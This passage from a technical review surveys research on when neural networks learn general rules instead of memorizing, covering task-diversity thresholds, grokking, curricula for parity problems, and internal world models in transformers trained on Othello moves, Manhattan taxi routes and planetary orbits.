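where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the amount by which stored tasks lower the training loss, and ΔC is a measure of their extra complexity. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence from the data builds up. Early in training ΔC dominates, so the simpler general rule has the advantage. As N grows, the gain in fit can outweigh it. More tasks make the stored-task predictor more complex and usually reduce its advantage in fit, so the reversal comes much later. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔC and halving ΔL would delay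 it 16-fold.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a formula's three constants to part of their data and could then predict the outputs of transformers at other stages of training and other levels of task diversity. In linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance on average. The fit also implied that the penalty for complexity is smaller in wider networks, which is consistent with their greater tendency to memorize. However, they estimated complexity by compressing computer code and data for each predictor, and what is simple for a compression program may not be simple for a transformer. The formula also doesn't identify the mechanism that produces the transformers' behavior.

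### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that speed and capacity can each set a threshold in the same network. They trained small transformers on sequences from M Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities.

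A network can solve this task by counting which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the input, which works for any chain. Alternatively, it can identify which of the M training chains produced the sequence and retrieve that chain's transition probabilities from its parameters. Identification gives good predictions from shorter sequences, but it only works for chains from training.

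Gibson and colleagues identified the mechanism behind each method. For counting, the network uses an induction head, a pair of attention steps that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. For identification, it condenses the whole sequence into a vector that indicates which chain produced it. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain, which shows that the network uses the vector to make predictions.

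Below the lower threshold of about 94 chains, the networks memorized and never learned the general counting method. To test whether learning speed was responsible, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting mechanism without changing the network's architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the relevant part of the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. Both results fit a race between the mechanisms.

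Above 94 chains the networks learned to count, but with enough further training many of them switched to identification. The time before the switch grew with the number of chains, M, roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − M)². By this formula, counting would last four times as long with 6,000 chains as with 5,000. Gibson and colleagues extrapolate to an upper threshold near 7,000, beyond which the network can't store the chains well enough to benefit from them. Another method put the threshold at about 5,000. In a stripped-down model of the identification mechanism, removing one layer from the part that turns the chain's identity into probabilities lowered the upper threshold tenfold, which suggests that the threshold depends on the network's capacity.

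In these networks, speed determined whether the general solution appeared, and capacity probably determined whether it lasted. Earlier experiments may have supported different accounts because they measured different thresholds.

### Why a general solution can fade

Researchers call the temporary appearance of a general solution transient generalization. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated when it should occur from the properties of the data alone. Their artificial documents each have one of M topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for V possible words. The general predictor ignores the topics and estimates the probability of a word from its count so far:

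(count + 1) / (t + V),

where t is the number of words read. If V is 32 and a word has appeared 3 times among the first 8, its estimated probability is 4/40, or 0.1. The specialized predictor works out which of the M topics it is reading and uses that topic's stored probabilities.

The general predictor has about V² adjustable numbers, so the amount of data needed to learn it does not depend on M. The specialized predictor has about M × V. With V = 32 words and M = 512 topics, that is 1,024 numbers for the general predictor and 16,384 for the specialized one. A network should therefore learn the general predictor first and begin to specialize when the number of training words is on the order of M × V. After that, its excess loss should halve each time the data double. Cagnetta and Christensen confirmed these predictions in one-layer transformers without fitting any constants.

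They conclude that the general solution must eventually give way to memorized answers as the data grow, unless a limit on parameters or training prevents it. Raventós and colleagues' small network seems to have had such a limit. Storing 4,096 tasks of eight numbers each takes 32,768 numbers, and the longest runs trained the network on about a billion sequences, yet it showed no sign of moving away from ridge regression. Shortage of data cannot explain this, which leaves capacity or learning speed. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that such networks are stable, because their own networks drifted slowly toward the stored tasks even at high task diversity. No finite training run can rule out a drift that takes much longer than the run itself.

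In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the general copying mechanism fades because of weight decay, a penalty that continually pulls parameters toward zero, and not simply because the network gets better at using stored tasks. As memorization accounts for more of the answers, less error remains to maintain the copying mechanism against this pull. They saw copying fade when they penalized the copying part of the network more heavily than the memorizing part. Their theory implies that copying persists if the copying part is not penalized.

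Cagnetta and Christensen object to calling the later solution "memorizing", since it stores the topics and not the training documents. This matters for distinguishing world models from lookup-like heuristics, because a specialized network may represent every training environment accurately and still have no method for an unfamiliar one. It would appear to generalize perfectly if tested only on fresh samples from the training environments.

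### Grokking

In other tasks, networks first memorize answers and later learn a general rule. In this phenomenon, called grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but fails on new examples, then much later starts answering those correctly too. Power and colleagues first reported it in small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With a modulus of 17, 9 + 12 gives 4, because the count returns to 0 after 16.

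A run in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) shows how long the delay can be. The network trained on 158 of the 289 ordered pairs of numbers modulo 17 and answered all 158 correctly after about 400 steps. Its accuracy on the other pairs passed 50% only after about 7,000 steps and 90% after about 10,500, about 26 times as long as it took to fit the training pairs.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that networks that have grokked modular addition use sparse Fourier circuits, a finding it credits to Nanda and colleagues. In effect, the network represents each number as an angle on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the sum automatically returns to zero after 16. This is a small but clear case of a network replacing separately memorized sums with a structure that captures how all the numbers relate to one another.

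Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay by the cost of each solution. A circuit here means a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into outputs. Training lowers the total

prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where θ is the list of all parameters, ‖θ‖ is their overall size, or norm, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is correct, the network can lower the prediction loss further by becoming more confident, which takes larger parameters. Weight decay pushes the other way. Training therefore tends to strengthen the more efficient circuit, the one that reaches a given level of confidence with smaller parameters.

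Grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they trained the strengths of two ready-made circuits. When they made the general circuit less efficient, performance on new examples never improved. When both circuits learned equally quickly, performance on new examples improved without delay.

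Memorization becomes less efficient as there is more to memorize. Suppose, for illustration, that each memorized sum adds 1 unit to ‖θ‖² and that the general rule adds 60 units however many sums it covers. Memorizing 30 training pairs then adds less than the rule does, while memorizing 158 adds more. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point, here 60 pairs, the critical dataset size.

From this account they predicted two effects that nobody had reported. First, a network that has already grokked should return to memorized answers if training continues on a dataset well below the critical size. They observed this and named it ungrokking. Second, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might settle on a mixture of both circuits. In one such case, accuracy on new examples rose late in training, but only to 83%. Ungrokking is especially informative because it can occur when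 researchers remove training examples without adding any that conflict with the general rule.

Grokking and transient generalization differ because memorization improves on the general rule's predictions only in the second. In modular addition, the general rule already fits every training pair, and memorized sums are less efficient than the rule once there are enough of them, so longer training favors the rule. In the regression and topic tasks, using stored information about the training tasks improves predictions even on fresh data from the training environments, so longer training can favor memorization.

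### Weight decay and network size

In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), the delay before one-layer transformers grokked was almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay. The delay also grew with the modulus, but a larger modulus also means more training examples. To add examples without changing the modulus, the researchers trained one network on two to four copies of addition modulo 31, each with its own symbols. The delay stayed within about a third of the value expected for a single copy. The number of examples can therefore determine whether a network groks at all but have little effect on how long grokking takes.

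Too much weight decay prevents the network from fitting the data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of weight decay and learning rate (the size of each training step). The runs fell into four groups, and the table gives one example of each.

| Outcome | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new pairs | Learning rate | Weight decay |
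|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Ends above 90% | Ends at 90% or below | 0.87 | 0.00003 |
| Grokking | Ends above 90% | Ends above 90% | 2.36 | 0.00012 |
| Forgetting | Passes 90%, then falls below it | Not used to classify | 1.43 | 0.00125 |
| No fitting | Never passes 90% | Not used to classify | 28.7 | 0.00019 |

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise found that weight decay had the most influence, though only a narrow range of values was useful. Five networks of the same width began to generalize when their parameters had shrunk to similar sizes, even though the networks differed in architecture and other settings. Two of them reached nearly identical sizes before grokking, but one got there 6.9 times faster than the other. This suggests that architecture and these other settings mainly change how fast the parameters shrink.

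Varma and colleagues' successful predictions favor the circuit-efficiency account for the cases they studied, but other mechanisms could produce the same late jump. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists several, including the slow formation of useful representations and a late change in how the network learns. It also describes how networks that start with large parameters fit the training set quickly and generalize only after weight decay has slowly shrunk those parameters.

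According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of weight decay should not change the critical dataset size, because weight decay penalizes both circuits equally. But in the regression experiments, Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay consistently lowered the number of tasks needed for a general solution, though it also reduced accuracy somewhat. The two results are compatible because the critical dataset size applies to networks that have finished training and to solutions that both fit the data. In the regression task, the solution based on stored tasks fits better, so a stronger penalty on complexity can shift the network toward the general one.

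Larger networks can memorize more tasks, which in several of these experiments raised the threshold for general solutions. But small networks are not reliably better at finding general rules. The systematic study of grokking found no steady relation between depth and the delay before generalization. Some rules also need several layers to compute, so a network can be too small for the general solution as well as for the memorized one.

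### The order of examples

Even when a network can represent a general rule and the data determine it, training may not find it. Parity functions are a standard example. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among k particular positions is odd. The network must learn which positions matter. If the bits are random, knowing any k − 1 of the relevant bits does not help predict the answer, so a partly correct guess about the positions does not reduce the loss.

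A curriculum, a chosen order of training examples, can supply partial clues. Suppose the answer depends on five positions and each bit has a 5% chance of being 1. When one of the five relevant bits is 1, the answer is "odd" about 83% of the time, because the other four are usually all 0, compared with 17% when that bit is 0. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, both figures would be 50%. A network that starts on these sparse strings can identify the relevant positions one at a time and then move on to ordinary strings.

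In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), Cornacchia and Mossel showed that training in stages on strings from different distributions can greatly reduce the computation needed to learn parities. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) isolates the effect of order. It proves that learning parity from a random mix of sparse and ordinary strings is roughly as hard as learning it from ordinary strings alone, but that presenting the sparse strings first can make parity learnable from the same data within a given number of steps.

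Starting with fewer examples can also help. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) found that transformers with a fixed training budget sometimes failed on larger datasets because they had not yet fitted the data. The researchers therefore trained first on a tenth of the data and then on all of it, and the best schedule spent 90% of the training on the smaller set. With 16-bit strings, networks could learn the correct function from about 8,000 of the 65,536 possible strings and answer all the test strings correctly. Many other functions fit the same 8,000 answers, so this also reflects simplicity bias, networks' tendency to learn simpler functions when several fit the data.

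Training on easier problems first does not make up for a lack of computation. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trained models on parities of up to 10 bits, using a curriculum of 20 phases of increasing difficulty. Models that could also produce a growing number of intermediate tokens before answering stayed close to 100% accuracy. Models with the curriculum but no intermediate tokens became steadily less accurate as the parities got longer. Models with neither stayed at 50%, which is chance. Intermediate steps help because they turn one hard problem into a series of easy ones. A model can combine the parity of the first two relevant bits with the third bit to get the parity of the first three, and so on.

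A curriculum can also help a network learn several rules together. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), each rule determines the next number in a sequence from earlier ones. Networks trained on all the rules at once generalized with at most four rules, even when enlarged to six layers or a width of 4,096. Adding the rules one by one raised that limit to as many as ten. In a two-rule version, accuracy on the first rule fell when the second was introduced, then recovered as training continued.

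These experiments suggest that a network may need many different tasks for training to favor a general rule over memorized answers, yet may fail to learn the rule if it is trained on all of them from the start. The schedules were mostly fixed in advance, unlike adaptive curricula, which change with the learner's progress.

### What carries over from toy tasks

Small artificial tasks let researchers change one training pressure at a time. Raventós and colleagues could add data without adding tasks, and Gibson and colleagues could slow one mechanism without altering the rest of the network. This is rarely possible in experiments on large models, because larger datasets are usually also more varied, and different models are usually trained on different data.

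The numerical thresholds do not carry over to other settings. They range from 94 Markov chains to more than 16,000 regression tasks, and they shift with network size, input length and weight decay. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large text corpus into tasks and count them. Nguyen and Reddy add that natural tasks may not allow a clear distinction between memorizing and generalizing, and that large models may contain many competing mechanisms instead of two. Even in small networks, Gibson and colleagues' formula for how long the counting mechanism takes to form did not account for some effects of more sophisticated training methods.

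Each task in the in-context experiments is effectively a separate small world with its own rules. Taxi rides in Manhattan all come from one world, so adding rides does not add tasks. A network trained on more rides could learn the streets of Manhattan, but the task-diversity results give no reason to expect it to learn a general method for navigating cities.

Modular addition is a closer comparison because its training data also come from a single large table with a compact structure behind it. Under the efficiency argument, weight decay is another reason, besides limited capacity, to expect the network to learn a map instead of storing moves when there are many rides. But a street map is much less regular than a circle of numbers, and the network must also learn to search it. Testing whether ordinary training finds such a structure requires experiments on sequence models trained in richer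 worlds.

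## Sequence models trained on board games and street maps

Othello is more complex than modular addition, but its rules are still exact. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. The moves so far determine the whole position, but working it out takes many steps because a disc can change color several times.

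### The board inside an Othello network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next move in a game from the moves before it. The training data contained only the names of the squares, with no information about the board's layout, the colors or the rules. One network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 games from human championships. The random-game network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one.

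The random-game network had not simply memorized games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on 20 million games that never opened with one of them, C5, which left out a quarter of the tree of possible games. This copy's error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network.

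To test whether the network uses this information, they changed its activity step by step until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

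The need for a nonlinear probe weakened this evidence because a flexible probe may compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is right for up to 99.6% of squares if it labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. The network represents discs in the same way, so its code for a black disc reverses every turn. Adding the directions for these categories to the network's activity changed its predictions about as effectively as the earlier edits, with 0.10 errors per position. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe succeeds even on a single-layer network, which suggests that shallow computations recover much of the board.

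The board representation does not explain all of the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represented the whole board correctly. This became more common toward the end of the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move and simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed late-game predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors per position, so the network seems to use both the board representation and simpler cues.

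### Many local rules

An eight-layer transformer cannot work out the position in a 60-move game of Othello by replaying the moves, as a person would, because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need as many layers as there are moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that Lin and co-workers found in 2024, in which many neurons each apply a rule to a small part of the board. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, because the move may have captured the discs on B4 and C4. But if the move captured discs in another direction instead, B4 and C4 could still belong to the player about to move, and other parts of the network have to correct the mistake.

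Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons.

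Singh and colleagues also removed only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain square legal. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. The effect is specific but far from complete, and they conclude that the network has other prediction mechanisms that they missed. They point to separate work on circuits that carry changes of ownership across turns, and these circuits do not fit a rule-based description.

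A set of local rules can count as a world model if together they produce a representation of the board that the network uses. The formal definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg does not require the network to compute that representation by one short procedure. The Othello network meets the definition's conditions closely: a linear probe can read the board from the network's activations, no comparably simple function computes the discs' colors from the list of moves, and editing the represented board changes the network's predictions.

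Local rules also take far less space to store than whole games. An 8 × 8 board has only 1,036 combinations of a square, a direction and a number of trapped discs, but an enormous number of possible games. Rules that check one line at a time can work on any board, including boards that no legal game can produce, which may be why the edits succeeded on those boards.

The local rules lack generality. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system has some understanding if its internal model captures real regularities compactly and supports reliable predictions, and Freeborn argues that deep networks often divide this ability among fragments that are each reliable only locally. The Othello network fits that description. Its rule for A4 doesn't apply to the same pattern one row down, so it needs another rule there, and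 these experiments provide no evidence that it could handle a larger board.

### Expert games and random games

Vafa and colleagues tested both of the original Othello networks using only their outputs. Different openings can lead to the same board, and from then on they allow the same moves. For their compression test, they sampled 30 plausible continuations of one opening from the network, then checked whether it gave every move in them a probability above 1% after another opening that led to the same board. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

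They also replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones. When they did this on 10% of turns, the random-game network completed 97% of games without an illegal move, and the championship network completed only 5%. This is stronger evidence than the compression score, because a network trained on expert play should give weak but legal moves a very low probability. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random players would in theory show a network every possible move, including bad moves that champions avoid.

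However, the random-game network also had about 180 times as many training games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on varying numbers of games, and their results show how much the number matters. When tested on the same kind of games it was trained on, a GPT-2 model without earlier language training chose an illegal move 13.6% of the time after 200,000 random games, 10.4% after 2 million and less than 0.1% after the full set of nearly 24 million. Its error rate was 5.6% after about 113,000 championship games, so random play is not easier to learn. The Othello results therefore can't show whether the random-game network coped with forced moves because its games were more varied or because there were more of them.

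Yuan and Søgaard regard their study as stronger evidence that language models learn the board, but their main new measure compares the networks with one another. They fitted a linear mapping from one network's activity to another's, using networks trained on only 20,000 games, and found similarities of up to 97.2%. The most similar pair, BART and Mistral, still chose illegal moves about a third of the time on random games, so the similarity does not show that either network represented the board accurately.

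### Taxi networks with apparently incoherent maps

The Manhattan experiments allow a better comparison of training data. Vafa and colleagues created three sets of rides. The shortest-paths set replaces each real taxi trip with the shortest route between its endpoints. The noisy-shortest-paths set does the same under 50 random patterns of traffic delay. They generated the random-walks set by starting each ride at a random crossing, taking random exits for a random number of turns, and listing the last crossing as the destination.

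All three networks did well on standard tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current crossing more than 90% of the time. For origin-destination pairs absent from training, the shortest-path network produced the shortest route 97% of the time. These pairs were not entirely new, however, because a longer training ride can contain a route between the same two points. For example, a ride from Wall Street to Harlem that passes through Union Square includes a route from Union Square to Harlem. A table listing a move for each current position and destination could therefore handle that pair even if no training ride started at Union Square.

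The compression scores were only 0.10 for shortest paths, 0.05 for noisy shortest paths and 0.50 for random walks. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks allowed different continuations from different states. The random-walk network recovered essentially all of the continuations that distinguish two states, while the shortest-path and noisy-path networks recovered 20% and 24%. These low figures are partly a product of the test, because a network trained on shortest paths has learned correctly that most legal turns never occur in them, so it may be right to reject a legal continuation.

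Forced turns do not raise this problem. When a random legal turn replaced the network's choice 10% of the time, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 8% for the network trained on shortest paths and from 96% to 3% for the one trained on noisy shortest paths. The network trained on random walks still completed every ride.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that each network's routes implied. They used the real streets wherever a route was valid. When a network took a turn that didn't exist, they added the new street that made as many of the following turns valid as possible. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they mislabelled random turns in valid routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's world model was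 incoherent and that its errors were not just occasional slips.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" also reports similar gaps in language models that solved logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on the compression test, which measures whether a model treats sequences that lead to the same state as equivalent.

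### A faithful map with overlapping crossings

Beckmann and colleagues studied the activations of the same random-walk network. They averaged the activations at each crossing over many rides, then subtracted the average over all crossings. This gives one direction in activation space per crossing. On new rides, these averages identified 99.6% of crossings with at least 90% accuracy.

In a test called teleportation, the researchers subtracted the direction for the taxi's true crossing from the network's activity and added the direction for another crossing. Both crossings were one turn from the destination but required different turns to reach it. After the edit, the network chose the right turn for the new crossing in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the researchers used random crossings and 0% without an edit. The network's activity also contains information about the streets. A probe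 trained on three quarters of the crossings correctly identified where a given turn would lead from the remaining crossings 89.2% of the time.

The network chooses between legal turns using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a two-dimensional part of its activity where the angle represents the direction from the current crossing to the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi went that way, with a median deviation of 18.1° over up to 12 turns. When they removed it, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of turns remained legal. The network's knowledge of the streets is therefore partly separate from its ability to head toward a goal.

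The crossings interfere with one another because the network stores them in superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions. Perpendicular directions don't interfere, but a space of 1,600 dimensions can't hold 4,516 of them, one for each crossing. The network packs the crossings even more tightly than this requires, with 90% of the variation in only 244 dimensions. Each crossing's direction is on average 48.1° from its nearest neighbor. The cosine of 48.1° is about 0.67, so a signal for the true crossing also activates its nearest neighbor at about two thirds of the strength.

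At a signal strength of 450, typical of routes that pass the compression test, the true crossing is more active than this neighbor by about 150, a comfortable margin. At 171, the median for the most severe type of failure, the margin is only 57, about as large as the ordinary noise in the code. A wrong crossing can then become the most active one, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at that crossing but not at the taxi's real position.

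The arrangement of the crossings limits the damage when the network confuses two of them. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the crossings into 104 groups by their sets of legal turns, and 91% of crossings had a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this arrangement affordance packing. If the network confuses two crossings with the same exits, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover its true position from the crossings it passed earlier. In later work using a method called the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues treated such grouping as a weakness, but here it coexists with an accurate map.

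The failures mostly occur in situations that are rare in training. Destinations in the map-drawing test were a median of 32 turns away, compared with 9 in training. In total, 57.4% of illegal turns happened at least 60 turns into a ride and at least 20 turns from the destination, although such states made up 5.4% of test states and 0.1% of training states. This also suggests why the implied map looked worse than a map with random mistakes. After losing track of its position, a network may make several turns that fit some other crossing, and random mislabelling does not reproduce this pattern.

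The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and found that the network's activity represented the correct crossing after both routes in every pair. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The low score therefore seems to reflect errors during the long continuations. This agrees with Vafa and colleagues' own finding that the random-walk network scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn.

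Beckmann and colleagues also strengthened the signal for the true crossing throughout each ride. This raised the share of long rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of rides with forced turns that succeeded from 63.1% to 71.9%. The change prevented about two thirds of the failures on long rides but only about a quarter of those under forced turns, so the weak signal explains only part of the poor detour performance.

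### Coverage, data size and network size

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three original networks and to two smaller ones trained on random walks, one of which was also trained to predict its own next internal state. In the table, a crossing counts as reliably decoded if the method identifies it at least 90% of the time, and the detour test forces the least likely legal turn 75% of the time.

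| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks, large | Random walks, small | Random walks, small, extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers × width | 12 × 768 | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 384 | 48 × 384 |
| Tokens in dataset (billions) | 0.12 | 1.68 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Tokens seen, with repeats (billions) | Not specified | 8.39 | 4.74 | 28.41 | 28.41 |
| Crossings reliably decoded | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
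| Crossings where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Next crossing correct in street probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Average angle to nearest crossing | 35.9° | 38.0° | 48.1° | 47.1° | 42.2° |
| Dimensions holding 90% of variation | 162 | 251 | 244 | 210 | 183 |
| Crossings closest to own legal-turn group | 41.0% | 41.1% | 91.4% | 88.2% | 84.7% |
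| Crossings with all legal turns recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Compass steering error | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° | 17.3° | 17.6° |
| Long rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Detour success | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression score | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The gap between the shortest-path network and the large random-walk network can't be attributed to coverage alone, because the random-walk network also had about 40 times as much data and 17 times as many parameters. Comparing other pairs of networks helps separate these factors.

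Network size does not explain these differences. The noisy-path network and the large random-walk network have the same 1.5-billion-parameter architecture, yet the share of reliably decoded crossings was 17.1% in the noisy-path network and 99.6% in the random-walk network. The small random-walk networks also do well. Outside their input and output layers, they and the shortest-path network each have about 85 million parameters, by the usual estimate for transformers (12 × number of layers × width²).

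Training length does not explain the result either, since the noisy-path network processed more tokens in total than the large random-walk network. But its dataset was only about a third as large, and it trained on the same rides five times.

Beckmann and colleagues' measurements during training suggest that dataset size is unlikely to explain this remaining gap. They trained a small random-walk network with 256 sequences of 256 tokens per step, so by step 10,000 it had seen at most 0.66 billion tokens, well under half of the noisy-path dataset. By then, they could reliably decode 71.1% of crossings, and the network succeeded on 29.0% of detours. For the noisy-path network, which had more data and far more parameters, they could reliably decode only 17.1% of crossings, and it succeeded on 0.2% of detours.

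The same calculation weakens the comparison with shortest paths. The shortest-path dataset's 0.12 billion tokens correspond to about 1,800 steps of random-walk training. The random-walk network's share of reliably decoded crossings was 8.8% at step 1,500 and 21.8% at step 3,000. The shortest-path network's 12.7% falls between these, so its small dataset alone could explain its low score.

Random walks visit crossings more evenly than real taxi trips do. They also make the next turn hard to predict, so a network lowers its loss by learning every legal exit, not just the best one. Unlike an efficient route, a random walk is not determined by its origin and destination, so the network has to keep track of where the taxi is. The experiments do not separate these effects, but they suggest that the useful variety is in what can happen next, because noisy shortest paths added 50 traffic patterns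 and about 14 times as much data with little benefit.

### What the networks learn first

In the training run with repeated measurements, the network learned legal turns and the direction of the goal well before it could locate itself reliably. At step 1,500, the method recovered the full set of legal turns for 86.8% of crossings, and the compass error was 24.6°, compared with 18.3° at the end. But only 8.8% of crossings could be decoded reliably at that step, compared with 99.6% by step 300,000. Over the same period, the share of long rides that avoided illegal turns rose from 3.3% to 95.0%.

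The grouping by legal turns also appeared early. The share of crossings closest to their own group rose to 98.3% at step 10,000, then fell to 89.0% as the network separated the crossings within each group. The network apparently learned what kind of crossing the taxi was at before it learned which crossing it was. The early solution resembles a set of heuristics, and further training turned it into a more detailed map instead of replacing it. These results come from only one run.

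The networks trained on efficient routes seem to have completed only part of this process. They track direction nearly as well as the random-walk networks, but most of their crossings are hard to decode. Direction and partial information about position seem to be enough for following familiar routes but not for recovering from a forced turn.

### What behavioral and internal tests miss

Behavioral tests can't distinguish a faulty map from a sound map that the network fails to use, and they can make a habit look like a lack of ability. The large random-walk network took routes 3.7 times as long as necessary, much like the walks it trained on. When Beckmann and colleagues adjusted a single direction in its activity, that ratio fell to 1.26, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%. Agreement between routes can also be misleading, because a network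 can be consistently wrong. After 200 steps of training, the small network scored 0.40 on compression although only 1.8% of its long rides avoided illegal turns.

Internal measurements depend on the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe identified the current crossing with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the method based on average activity. The low figures in the table therefore do not mean that the network lacks information about position. But the probe's directions were worse at changing the network's behavior. Teleportation worked 20.5% of the time with them and 35.5% of the time with the averages.

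A good internal map also doesn't guarantee reliable navigation. The large random-walk network scored higher than the small one on teleportation and on the street probe but succeeded on fewer detours. On long rides, it misidentified its position on 1.52% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the small network, which had trained six times as long on the same data.

Neither kind of evidence yet shows that these networks can search their maps for a route. The compass points toward the destination, but planning also requires finding a way around when the direct route is blocked. A more direct test than forced turns would be to close a street, tell the network, and check whether it takes a different route before reaching the closure.

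## Changing what a sequence model predicts and what it sees

The Othello and taxi experiments mostly tested networks on the task they were trained on. Another test is to give a trained network a little data about a new task in the same world and see how it generalizes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to planetary orbits, a world governed by Newton's law of gravity.

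### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which turned the orbits into sequences of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

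Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force. Its predictions were poor when it was given labels for 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. This produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure found Newton's law in all five samples when they applied it to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions.

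One possible objection is that an orbit reveals very little about the planet's mass, which cancels out of the equation of motion when the star is much heavier. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the law it implied was still wrong.

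In a small additional test, three large language models from 2025 were each given 10 labelled values out of 450 and not told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, but these models are now far behind the best ones.

### The inductive bias probe

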